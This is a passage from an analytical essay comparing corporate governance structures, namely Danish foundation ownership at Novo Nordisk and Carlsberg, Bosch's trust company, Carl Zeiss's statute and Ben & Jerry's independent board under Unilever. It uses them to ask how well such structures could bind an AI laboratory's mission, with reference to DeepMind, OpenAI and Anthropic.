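After Google refused to give DeepMind legal independence, Hassabis came to prefer relying on trust and having a say in decisions. Turner reports that Hassabis doubted the members of an independent board would "do the right thing" under real pressure. That doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI's board had every formal power when it fired Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make its decision last.

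A veto in a separate DeepMind would have covered only DeepMind, and Google Brain could still have built models for the Pentagon. Hassabis stayed at Google and came to run AI development for the whole company, with far more computing power than an independent laboratory could have afforded. Insiders have sometimes changed what Google did. The 2018 protest ended its work on Maven, and in 2026 Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out once before and because its researchers had backed Anthropic in court.

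Insiders did not get binding limits into the April deal. Turner had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-member review body. Managers could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose this to AI staff every year. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, and Turner says he never received an assessment. He considers the final terms weaker than those OpenAI accepted. Turner campaigned against the deal and did not see the negotiations, and he admits he cannot rule out that Hassabis prevented something worse. Still, if Hassabis could not secure one binding restriction on the use he had once tried to forbid, his influence was a poor substitute for a right to refuse.

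Anthropic faced the same demand from the Pentagon and kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and was labeled a supply-chain risk as a result. Its managers made that decision, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have used its powers. The managers could decide because Anthropic had no parent company that could sign the contract for them. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of independence from a parent company than for the value of a veto held by trustees.

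Personal influence also ends when the person leaves or changes jobs. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but his successor will not inherit a right to veto anything. The founders' best chance to secure such a right was in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell and Facebook had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind too.

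## Novo Nordisk and Danish foundation ownership

Google could turn down DeepMind's founders because it held every vote in their company. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, a foundation with no owners holds most of the votes. The foundation's board needs the Danish state's permission to change the foundation's purpose. In late 2025 the foundation replaced most of the company's board in under four weeks, but the dispute was about how to run the business, not about the foundation's charitable purpose.

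### From the foundation to the listed company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives money to scientific, humanitarian and social causes. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it wholly owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which is the controlling shareholder of Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* puts its stake in Novo Nordisk at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

The two figures differ because each Novo Nordisk A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, and the public can buy only B shares. The published percentages imply that A shares make up about 24.1% of all shares. The votes per 1,000 shares are as follows, counting each B share as one vote.

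| Shares | Number | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares, all held by Novo Holdings | 241 | 10 | 2,410 |
| B shares held by Novo Holdings | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| B shares held by everyone else | 719 | 1 | 719 |
| All shares | 1,000 | | 3,169 |

Novo Holdings has 2,450 of the 3,169 votes, or 77.3%. Even if Novo Nordisk more than doubled its number of shares by selling new B shares to the public, the A shares alone would still carry a majority of the votes.

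The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter forbids the sale of the A shares, so its board would have to get the charter changed before selling them. OpenAI's nonprofit is under no such ban, and its board could decide to give up the Class N shares that carry its veto.

### Two texts with different guardians

Novo Nordisk's purpose clause is in its articles of association, which shareholders can amend. Since 2004 the articles have also committed the company to acting in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way, but this commitment is too vague to rule out much.

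Danish company law generally requires an amendment to the articles to win two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. Novo Holdings can therefore block any amendment with its votes, but may be unable to pass one because it owns so little of the capital. If holders of just over 14% of the capital attended and voted against a new purpose, they would hold more than a third of the capital represented and the amendment would fail. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders can use their special share to pass an amendment even if every public investor opposes it.

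The foundation has its own charter, which Novo Nordisk's shareholders cannot change. Under Danish law it is an enterprise foundation, which means its founder gave up the assets irrevocably. Founders can choose a foundation's purpose fairly freely, since a new foundation has to notify the authorities but does not need their approval, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). Later changes to the charter do require approval.

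Danish foundations did not always need the state's consent to amend their charters. The law professor Rasmus Feldthusen writes that Denmark had no general legislation on foundations until 1985. Before then, a foundation could choose to seek royal confirmation of its charter, which brought public supervision and made amendments subject to consent. Parliament later made the state's veto compulsory for all foundations.

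### How a foundation changes its purpose

Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the official text of the Act on Enterprise Foundations as of March 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The foundation's board recommends the change. A simple majority is enough unless the charter requires more, but every director must have had the chance to take part.
2. The Danish Business Authority, the government agency that supervises these foundations, decides whether to allow it.
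3. If the change affects the foundation's purpose or its rules on grants, the Business Authority must first obtain the consent of a second agency, the Department of Civil Affairs.

The procedure applies even if the charter lets the board or someone else amend it, so a founder cannot avoid the procedure by giving the board that power.

The Danish officials must consent to a change of purpose, so the purpose stays as it is if they do nothing. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, can go ahead with a change if California's attorney general lets the 21-day notice period pass.

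Danish officials are also better placed to find out what a foundation is doing. The Business Authority can demand any information it needs and appoint investigators at the foundation's expense. The foundation's auditor must report any breach of the charter unless it is minor or promptly corrected. The board needs the Authority's consent for extraordinary transactions that could endanger the foundation or make it impossible to follow the charter. Giving up control of Novo Nordisk would very likely count as such a transaction.

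The state can also change a charter against the board's wishes. The Business Authority may rewrite a provision that is unworkable or has proved clearly unsuitable, after negotiating with the board and with the consent of the Department of Civil Affairs. A founder who wants a purpose to last forever therefore has to trust Danish officials as well as future directors.

The Department of Civil Affairs used to approve a new purpose only if the old one had become impossible or clearly unsuitable. In May 2018 an appeals board rejected this test as too strict, according to the law firm NJORD's *Erhvervsankenævnet underkender Civilstyrelsens praksis for vedtægtsændringer*. Since then it has been enough that the old purpose has become unsuitable and that the change fits the founder's wishes. Without the word "clearly", a merely reasonable case for a change can succeed.

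In June 2026 the Danish business minister introduced a bill to abolish the second agency's veto, after an earlier version had lapsed when the government called an election. Lidegaard (2026), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, presented the change as one of several that would ease the burden on foundations. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026) explains that two agencies were involved to protect the founder's wishes. The ministry now thinks the Business Authority already weighs those wishes against the needs of the business, so a second review mainly adds delay.

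That may be true of most applications, but the 2018 case suggests the Department of Civil Affairs was the stricter of the two, so removing it would probably make purposes somewhat easier to change. The bill would put the looser test into the act, under which officials could allow a new purpose if the old one was impossible or difficult to follow, or had become unsuitable.

Another part of the bill would strengthen private vetoes. If a charter gives an outsider a role in governing the foundation, the officials could not let the board remove that role without the outsider's consent, except in special circumstances. A founder could use this rule to give a university, for example, a lasting right to choose directors.

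### Who chooses the directors

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board chooses its own members, except for some additional members whom employees elect. Managers and directors of the companies the foundation controls may not appoint its directors. This rule prevents the method that defeated the trust's special share in the earlier example of a company with seven directors.

The Business Authority can remove a foundation director who has become unfit, has acted in a way that makes them unworthy of the position, or can no longer serve because of a long illness. A policy disagreement is not grounds for removal. If nobody fills a seat as the charter requires, the Authority fills it.

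Employees have more formal influence than in any of the AI companies. If a Danish company has averaged at least 35 employees over three years, its employees can elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, with a minimum of two. These directors have the same votes and duties as the others. The act extends the system to enterprise foundations, with some limits.

| Board | Who chooses most of it | Employees' part |
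|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | The existing directors | Elect some directors, who by default vote only on matters concerning the business and not on new appointments |
| Novo Holdings | The foundation, as the only shareholder | The ordinary rights under company law |
| Novo Nordisk | The shareholders, so in practice Novo Holdings | Elected four directors, against eight elected by shareholders in October 2025 |

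The employees' directors could vote on a change to the foundation's charter that allowed it to sell its A shares, because that would concern the business. They probably couldn't vote on a change from funding medical research to supporting the arts, unless the charter provided otherwise. They couldn't block either change alone, because the other directors outnumber them.

### The board dispute of October and November 2025

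Before the dispute, Novo Nordisk had lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

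The disagreement became public on 21 October. The company's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. According to the statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board then considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and decided to call a shareholder meeting.

Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would not stand for election at the meeting. The other five directors would stay: four elected by employees, and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings. The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it agreed with the decision to hold a meeting and proposed Sørensen as the new chair.

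Shareholders other than the foundation had less than 23% of the votes, so they could not have blocked Sørensen's election even if all of them had attended and opposed him. The seven directors could have made the foundation vote them out, but they would have lost, and the company would have spent several more weeks with a board its main shareholder did not want. Shareholders elected Sørensen and three other new directors at the meeting on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

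One of the foundation's original candidates, Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out before the vote. The foundation chose not to replace him immediately and left the new board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March, in addition to one it had already named (Novo Nordisk, 2025). For the time being, the board had nine members. The employees' directors still held four seats, but their share of the board had risen from a third to four-ninths.

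Danish law allowed Sørensen to chair both boards. A foundation's chair may not normally be an executive of a company the foundation controls, but may chair that company's board. The two positions carry different duties. As a foundation director he must serve only the foundation's purpose and interests, while Novo Nordisk's directors must look after a company in which other investors own more than 70% of the capital. In remarks published by wallstreet-online, he promised to attend to the interests of "all shareholders of the company" and to talk to the minority, but those investors could not use their votes to hold him to this.

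Sørensen, still chair at the annual meeting on 26 March 2026, told shareholders that the company was changing its approach to patient care and market access and that the coming year would "test our determination and capabilities" (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The new board was thus pursuing a commercial recovery. Sales had grown by 10% in 2025 at constant exchange rates, so the foundation had intervened in a company that was disappointing its investors but was not close to failing.

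### Why the foundation's decision lasted

OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to act as they did in November 2023, and their decision was reversed within five days. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had several advantages. It had a successor ready who had run the company for 16 years. It said openly that it wanted a larger change to the board than Novo Nordisk's directors did, and the company's announcement confirmed this. Novo Nordisk had replaced its chief executive months earlier, so the managers staff worked for every day stayed in place.

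The staff also had less reason and less ability to revolt. Novo Nordisk depends on factories, patents and regulatory approvals that its employees could not take to a competitor, and no rival had offered to hire them all. Four employee-elected directors remained on the board throughout and could tell colleagues what was happening. An AI laboratory could copy employee-elected directors more easily than it could copy Novo Nordisk's reliance on factories.

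The episode is good evidence that a foundation with most of the votes can win a dispute over a company's direction. It is much weaker evidence that the foundation would defend a public purpose at its own expense. Nobody had proposed changing the company's articles or the foundation's charter, and the foundation had a financial reason to act, because its grants depend on income from Novo Holdings. A harder test would be a decision to sell insulin far more cheaply in poor countries that would reduce the foundation's grants.

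Both the foundation and Anthropic's trust can appoint directors, but only the foundation can fill every seat that employees do not and refuse an amendment to the company's articles. If its new directors had wanted to drop the responsibility clause, the foundation could still have voted against the change.

### Carlsberg's ownership rule

A foundation can sometimes persuade officials to loosen a rule that was meant to bind it. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it later became the brewery's controlling owner. Its charter required it to keep at least 51% of the company's share capital. This protected its control but limited the brewery's growth, because whenever Carlsberg issued shares to pay for an acquisition, the foundation had to buy about half of them or fall below 51%.

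In 2007, as Carlsberg was preparing to expand, the foundation obtained approval for a different rule that let its stake fall to a quarter of the capital as long as it kept 51% of the votes. Carlsberg also has A shares with ten times the votes of its B shares, so the foundation could meet the new rule comfortably while owning much less of the company. The following year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and Carlsberg raised money for its part by issuing new shares.

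The change is easy to defend because the old rule was meant to keep the foundation in control, and the new one does this more directly while letting the business raise money. However, a foundation with a quarter of the capital bears only a quarter of the loss when it makes a bad decision for the company. The officials let the foundation reduce its financial stake so the company could grow, but required it to keep control.

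Carlsberg's foundation is also unusual in that the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, not the sitting directors, elects new directors from among the academy's members. Most Danish foundations have no such outside elector, and this has become a political issue. In a publication for its 150th anniversary, Carlsberg's foundation acknowledged a debate about whether too few self-perpetuating boards hold too much power, and called such questions legitimate. State approval of charter changes does not address that criticism, because officials review changes to a foundation's purpose, not how its directors pursue it day to day.

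### Survival and performance

Several studies have found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as comparable firms with ordinary investors. Most of the evidence contradicts economists' earlier expectation that these companies would do badly because nobody gets rich by running them well. In 2018 Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues reported that Danish foundation-owned firms also carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

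Foundation-owned companies may last because of which companies founders chose to give away, rather than because a foundation owns them. Founders are more likely to have given away a company that was already profitable and had no pressing need for outside money. Such a company would probably have outlived its competitors under any owner. Researchers can compare firms of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure whether a founder had good reason to expect the business to last.

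The charters also affect the survival figures directly. *Erhvervsdrivende fonde og deres betydning for Danmark* (Rasmussen, 2026) notes that the charters normally require a foundation to keep its company and look after its survival. A rival therefore cannot buy the company and absorb it in a merger, which is how many successful firms disappear. Longer survival is partly a result of this ban on selling, and does not necessarily mean that the company is better managed or more faithful to its purpose.

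Comparing foundation-owned firms with one another avoids some of these problems. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School studied 113 such companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the people running the company. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. One explanation is that directors who are not involved in management find it easier to judge the results objectively. Poor performance could also reduce the distance, because a foundation may get more involved when its company is in trouble, as happened at Novo Nordisk.

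The finding is relevant to the shared directors at OpenAI, and it counts somewhat against Sørensen holding both chairmanships permanently. But it concerns financial performance, and none of these results measures how often a foundation has accepted lower profits to serve its purpose, which is what an AI company's founders would most need to know before copying the Danish model.

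## Robert Bosch and the separation of votes from profits

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company and is funded by the dividends. Robert Bosch GmbH, the German maker of car parts, power tools and household appliances, splits those roles between two bodies. A charity owns 94% of the capital without voting rights, and a trust company with almost no capital holds 93% of the votes. The trust company's partners can block any amendment to Bosch's articles, and changes to the partners' own rules don't need approval from a public authority.

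### Who owns Bosch and who votes

A GmbH is a German limited company whose shares do not trade on an exchange. By default each euro of its capital carries one vote, but the articles of association can change this, and Bosch's depart from it almost completely. The figures below combine the percentages in Bosch (2026) with finer detail from Bosch (2024) and Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

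| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity | About 94% | None |
| ERBO II, a nonprofit company the family set up | About 5% | None |
| Bosch itself | About 1% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the trust company | 0.01% | About 93% |
| The founder's descendants | 0.001% | About 7% |

The trust company's 0.01% is worth about €120,000 at face value, so its partners gain almost nothing personally from higher dividends.

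The Stiftung (German for "foundation") explains its lack of votes in two ways. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* says it transferred them to the trust company. Its audited accounts, Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*, state that its shares carry no votes under section 15 of articles dated April 1998, apparently Bosch's own. The Stiftung might be able to take back votes it had only lent by contract, but if the articles remove them, it needs an amendment, which the trust company can refuse.

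The separation lets the charity pursue its work without taking responsibility for how Bosch does business. It also means the charity does not control its income from Bosch, because the voting shareholders decide how much profit to pay out. Bosch's parent company earned €735 million in 2024 and paid out about a quarter of it. The charity received €166 million from Bosch in 2025.

The Stiftung still has some rights as an owner. Any shareholder in a GmbH can demand information from the managers, and holders of 10% of the capital can call a shareholders' meeting. The Stiftung could therefore make the trust company's partners discuss a proposal, but could not vote on it.

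### From the founder's will to the 1964 transfer

Robert Bosch founded his company in 1886. In his 1935 guidelines for the executors of his will, quoted in Bosch (2012), he wrote that he wanted to relieve hardship and promote people's "moral, physical, and intellectual development". He died in 1942.

Robert Bosch's seven executors had 30 years to carry out his wishes, according to IGM's *Archive of the Robert Bosch Foundation*. His will outlined three possible ownership structures, and the executors chose among them, according to stewards.gr, a site that promotes this form of ownership. In 1964 the family, which then owned the whole company, began transferring its capital to the charity that became the Robert Bosch Stiftung.

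The trust company, a partnership, grew out of the group of executors. German law generally ends an executor's authority 30 years after the death, so the Bosch executors' authority would have ended in 1972. A partnership has no such time limit, so their temporary control could become permanent.

In *Bosch*, the historians Bähr and Erker describe how the family shareholders contested the executors' reading of the will, first with the executors and later with the trust company's partners. As late as 1996, Hans Merkle, a retired head of the company, warned in a note that demands from the heirs could endanger Bosch's constitution. He saw a similar danger in letting scholars write the company's history.

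The family has since given up most of its remaining financial interest. In 2020 it announced that it was transferring its 7.4% stake to nonprofit bodies and keeping a tiny holding with about 7% of the votes.

### The partners of the trust company

Bosch named ten partners in a list that predates several changes in 2026. Two were general partners, who manage the partnership and are liable for its debts, and eight were limited partners. Most of them also helped run or supervise Bosch.

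| Role at Bosch | Partners |
|---|---|
| Chair of the supervisory board | Stefan Asenkerschbaumer |
| Other supervisory board members | Eberhard Veit, Christof Bosch, Elgar Fleisch, Michael Kaschke, Peter Spuhler |
| Managers | Stefan Hartung (chief executive), Christian Fischer (his deputy) |
| Neither | Gerd Chrzanowski, Lino Guzzella |

The trust company's partners are generally understood to choose their own successors. Bosch announces the changes afterwards. Chrzanowski left in March 2026 because the retail group he runs increasingly overlapped with Bosch's business. Bosch called his departure a precaution that both sides had agreed on. Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto, replaced him.

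Having managers among the partners does not seem to count as the same kind of conflict, although those managers help control the votes that decide who supervises them. Danish law restricts this overlap. The defense of Bosch's approach is that people who know the business are harder to mislead, and being misled was a problem for OpenAI's directors in 2023. The two managers among the ten partners also cannot outvote the other eight if each partner has one vote.

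Hartung's departure shows how closely the roles of chief executive and trust company partner are linked. He left both in June 2026, and Bosch replaced him as chief executive with Fischer, who was already a partner. Earlier that year Bosch had confirmed an extension of Hartung's contract. The company said he left at his own request, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other partners had lost confidence in him.

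### Amending Bosch's articles

Suppose the partners wanted Bosch to abandon car parts and become a property investor. The amendment would take three steps:

1. The managers or a shareholder put the change before a shareholders' meeting. As in Britain, no board has to propose it first.
2. Holders of at least three quarters of the votes cast approve it, and a notary records the decision.
3. The managers file it with the commercial register. It takes effect once the court that keeps the register enters it.

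If everyone votes, the trust company has 93 votes out of 100. An amendment needs 75, so the trust company can pass or block one alone. Blocking takes more than 25 votes, so the family can't do it with its 7, and the Stiftung has none. A company's articles can set a higher threshold, but 93% would also meet a requirement of 80% or 90%.

A merger or conversion also needs three quarters of the votes cast, so neither is an easier route like the one The Trade Desk found in Delaware.

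German lawyers distinguish a company's line of business from its basic purpose, such as making a profit or serving a charity. Most commentators think that changing the basic purpose requires every shareholder's consent, including those without votes, unless the articles say otherwise. Turning Bosch itself into a charity would therefore probably need the agreement of the Stiftung and the family, but moving from car parts to property would not. The trust company also could not cancel the Stiftung's dividends without the Stiftung's consent, because a shareholder must agree to lose a right that the others keep.

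Within the trust company, the number of partners who can block a change depends on a partnership agreement that is not public. Partners in a German partnership must decide unanimously unless they agree otherwise, and many agree on majority voting. With ten partners and one vote each, five could block a decision under a simple majority rule, and one could block it under the default rule of unanimity.

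Majority shareholders might try to ignore the articles instead of amending them. According to PwC's *Satzungsdurchbrechende Gesellschafterbeschlüsse bei der GmbH*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a departure with lasting effects to meet all the requirements for an amendment. In the case the paper discusses, however, the court upheld a single departure, the dismissal of a managing director. The rule makes it harder for a GmbH to depart permanently from its articles without a recorded vote. At Bosch it gives little protection against the trust company, which can win that vote.

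### Who can change the rules of the trust company and the Stiftung

The trust company's partners can rewrite their agreement among themselves, without publishing it or getting a state official's approval. If they decided that the founder's wish for financial independence no longer made sense, a partner who disagreed could go to court, but employees and the public would have no obvious way to enforce the will.

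The Stiftung is also less closely supervised than a foundation in the legal sense. German law lets organizations that are not legal foundations call themselves a Stiftung, and this one is a charitable GmbH. A legal foundation has no owners, and a state authority must approve amendments to its statute. Robert Bosch Stiftung has shareholders instead, and all of them sit on its board of trustees.

The board had eight members at the end of 2025. If they have equal votes, six can amend the Stiftung's articles and three can block an amendment. The Stiftung, the trust company and Bosch are legally separate, but they have people in common. Christof Bosch, the family's spokesperson, sits on the Stiftung's board, is a partner in the trust company and is a member of Bosch's supervisory board. Two other trustees, Rolf Bulander and the chair, Christoph Kübel, are former Bosch managers.

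The main outside check on the Stiftung is the tax office, which decides whether it still qualifies as a charity. The Stiftung's articles must reserve its assets for charitable purposes even if it closes. If the trustees removed that commitment, the tax office could demand up to ten years of back taxes. That is a serious threat to a body with about €5.4 billion in assets on its books, but the tax office could not block the change itself. The threat also protects only the charity's money, so the tax office would have no reason to object if the Stiftung moved from health care to the arts, or if the trust company changed Bosch's business.

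Outsiders have much more power in Denmark, where the state must approve a new foundation purpose, than they do at Bosch. Bosch relies on a small group of people who continue to respect the founder's wishes and would not make money by abandoning them. This arrangement has worked for about six decades, though it is impossible to know how often partners considered a change and decided against it.

### Employees' half of the supervisory board

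Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, oversees and can dismiss the managers. Under a 1976 law, employees of companies with more than 2,000 staff in Germany choose half of the supervisory board, or ten of the twenty seats in the largest companies.

At Bosch, those ten seats belonged to six works council leaders, a representative of senior staff and three officials of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Employees elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Its leaders know the factories well, and a seat on the supervisory board lets them question managers before a decision is final.

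The employee representatives on Bosch's supervisory board do not have a veto. If the board splits ten to ten, it votes again. If the second vote is also a tie, the chair gets two votes, and the shareholders' side wins eleven to ten. That side can also choose the chair alone if no candidate gets two thirds of the whole board. Bosch made Asenkerschbaumer chair from 2022, alongside his role as general partner of the trust company, so one of the people who control the shareholder votes also has the casting vote.

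To win a vote, the employees' side must persuade at least one of the ten shareholder representatives, six of whom were partners in the trust company. Even then, the result might not last, because shareholders in a GmbH can give its managers binding instructions and replace their own representatives. Employees have no vote on the articles of association.

In October 2026 Bosch announced that about 62,500 employees in Germany would move from the parent company into new subsidiaries, leaving just over 3,000 in the parent. According to Bosch's *Business/economy* (2026), the new companies are to begin work in August 2027. Employees should keep their ten seats, since the law counts subsidiaries' staff when applied to the parent. The car parts subsidiary would also be large enough to need its own supervisory board with equal representation.

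### What labor could do about the job cuts

Bosch announced its job cuts in stages from 2024. In September 2025 it announced about 13,000 more cuts in its car parts business. Particle.news' *Bosch Extends CEO Stefan Hartung’s Contract During Restructuring Drive* puts the total for that business at about 22,000 jobs in Germany by 2030. The household appliance subsidiary BSH is to cut about 2,400 more, and Bosch plans to end power tool production in Leinfelden.

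Labor representatives had several ways to respond, most of them outside the supervisory board.

| Power | What it can achieve |
|---|---|
| Votes on the supervisory board | Force a debate and a second vote, but not win a tie |
| Consultation before major changes | Delay the cuts while the works council negotiates over whether, when and how to make them |
| A social plan | Obtain severance and other compensation, if necessary through a binding decision by a conciliation board |
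| A job security agreement | Prevent compulsory layoffs until the agreement expires |
| A strike by the union | Put pressure on Bosch over pay or severance, once the relevant collective agreements allow it |

The job security agreement was the closest thing to a veto. In 2023, Bosch had agreed to rule out compulsory layoffs in its German car parts business until the end of 2027, which left it with measures such as early retirement and voluntary severance. This gave employees bargaining power, because Bosch had to offer terms good enough for people to leave. But the agreement protected only people already in their jobs and did not require Bosch to replace them after they left.

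Bosch set aside €2.7 billion for restructuring, mainly in its car parts business and in Germany, according to Pal (2026) in *Bosch Reports €91 Billion in Sales for 2025, Profits Under Pressure*. Labor's powers probably made the job cuts slower and more expensive, but Bosch kept its plan to eliminate the jobs.

The move to subsidiaries has opened a new dispute. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Sorgen wegen Konzernumbau* (2026) reported that in November 2026 it was still unclear whether collective agreements would bind the new companies. This could matter a great deal after the first year, during which German law generally protects transferred employees from worse terms. Frank Sell, a works council leader and deputy chair of the supervisory board, made an appeal to the affected staff. His board seat gives him information and a platform, but he would need a negotiated agreement to secure their terms.

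Whether the cuts are mission drift depends on what the mission was. If the mission is the trust company's task of protecting Bosch's long-term existence and financial independence, the cuts serve the founder's wishes. Bosch cannot sell shares on the stock market without giving up part of that independence, so it needs profits to pay for new technology. Its operating margin in 2025 was only 2%, and Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bosch-Chef Stefan Hartung geht vorzeitig* (2026) describes a company suffering from a weak economy and losses.

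Employees could answer that Robert Bosch also cared about his workers, and that a company without impatient investors can wait longer for profits to recover. Both readings are reasonable, but the partners decide between them and can do so without amending the articles. A research lab that gave staff half its board seats on these terms would give them better information and a stronger position in negotiations, but no power to stop a determined owner.

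### The Carl Zeiss Foundation's permanent clauses

Robert Bosch left his executors a choice, but Ernst Abbe, the physicist who built up the optics company Carl Zeiss in Jena, tried to decide more in advance. He created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and later gave it his stakes in Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. His 1896 statute limited managers' pay to ten times the average worker's and gave employees rights to pensions and severance. He also declared that parts of the statute could not be amended.

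The foundation ran both businesses directly instead of owning shares in them. Zeiss and Schott were therefore liable for each other's debts, and neither could bring in a partner by issuing shares. In 2004 the foundation's administrators, with the state's approval, adopted a new statute that turned the businesses into two stock corporations with the foundation as their only shareholder. The argument for reform was that Abbe had wanted the companies to survive and the old structure had come to endanger them.

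Some on the employees' side objected that Abbe had meant his statute to bind later managers especially when they found it inconvenient. This is a serious objection, because almost any protection for workers can look like an obstacle when a business is in difficulty. But the reform kept arguably the most important restriction, which bars the foundation from selling its shares in Zeiss or Schott. Employees also gained a legal right to half the seats on the companies' supervisory boards, because the 1976 law covers stock corporations but not foundations.

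Abbe's permanent clauses failed to prevent the reform because the institutions responsible for enforcing them wanted to change them. Government ministers administered the foundation, and the state also had to approve the new statute. Like Google's promise to DeepMind's founders, the clauses needed someone independent to defend them.

Since 2023, German law has expressly allowed the founder of a new foundation to rule out amendments. But the authorities can dissolve a foundation that can no longer fulfil its purpose, so a founder who forbids every adaptation may lose the whole institution.

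Permanence is harder to achieve in a GmbH such as Bosch. *Infinites Satzungsrecht*, Lehmann's dissertation accepted in 2024, examines whether a GmbH's articles can contain unamendable clauses. The usual view is that the shareholders can still remove such a clause if they all agree. Such a clause at Bosch would give the family, with its 7%, a veto it does not have today.

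## Ben &amp; Jerry's independent board under corporate owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held most of the seats and had a written power to stop certain decisions. Employees at Bosch, by contrast, hold half the seats on the supervisory board but cannot outvote the shareholders' side. From 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost a series of disputes with Unilever, and in December 2025 the next owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, adopted rules that disqualified several of them.

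### The bargain of 2000

Unilever paid $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's, which valued the company at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement fixed the board at eleven seats, according to the text that co-founder Ben Cohen later gave a court (*Declaration of Ben Cohen*, 2022).

| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Who can have them removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 independent directors | The sitting independent directors | A majority of the independent directors |
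| 2 further directors | At first a company called Meadowbrook Lane, then the two directors themselves | The two directors together |
| 1 Unilever director | Unilever | Unilever |
| 1 chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of directors | Unilever, once the chief executive's employment ends |

Unilever's American subsidiary became Ben & Jerry's only shareholder, so it cast every vote. But it promised to elect the candidates the independent directors named and not to remove those directors unless a majority of them asked it to.

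The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. Six of the eleven directors could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that the act would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board, and it had the final say on the annual business plan. The directors had no explicit veto over Unilever itself.

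The agreement with Unilever let two named people enforce promises such as the living wage policy and a five-year presence in Vermont, but not the clauses on the social mission. Directors could also sue over appointments and removals. Otherwise, only the companies that signed the agreement could enforce the mission clauses, and it did not specify who would act for Ben & Jerry's if it had a claim against its owner. Food Online (2000) described a broader right, reporting that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

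The company's charter contained a mission statement about meeting human needs and eliminating injustice. But its purpose clause allowed "any lawful act or activity", and the merger agreement gave the independent directors no express veto over changes to either passage.

Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the board's permanence set the deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors quoted him in a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In it, they also credited the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and keeping genetically modified ones out. This is the directors' own account, but it suggests that the veto worked for years on product decisions.

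### The West Bank decision and the 2022 sale

In 2021 the board voted to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever supported the decision at first, according to the directors. In June 2022 Unilever sold the local business and the trademark rights to its Israeli licensee, who could keep selling ice cream in the settlements.

Unilever defended the sale by arguing that it was responsible for financial and operational decisions. The directors replied that the agreement put the trademark under their protection. Both positions had some support in the agreement. The board could block a trademark license that damaged the brand, but only if the chief executive was granting it, and Unilever had made the sale itself.

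The directors sued in July 2022. A judge refused to halt the sale while the case continued because the directors had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement stated that any breach would cause such harm.

A settlement that December left the sale in place, but Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to get its approval for decisions affecting the social mission. Unilever also agreed to give $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers. The directors later accused Unilever of rejecting Mittal's choices, including Human Rights Watch, and of missing payments to the farmers.

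### Statements the board could not publish

The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had silenced the company. They said that Unilever blocked a statement in December 2023 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board, and blocked three more statements over the next six months. *Ben & Jerry's is accusing its parent company of censorship* (Botros, 2025) reports a further allegation that Unilever's head of ice cream, Peter ter Kulve, barred a post mentioning Donald Trump shortly before Trump's inauguration.

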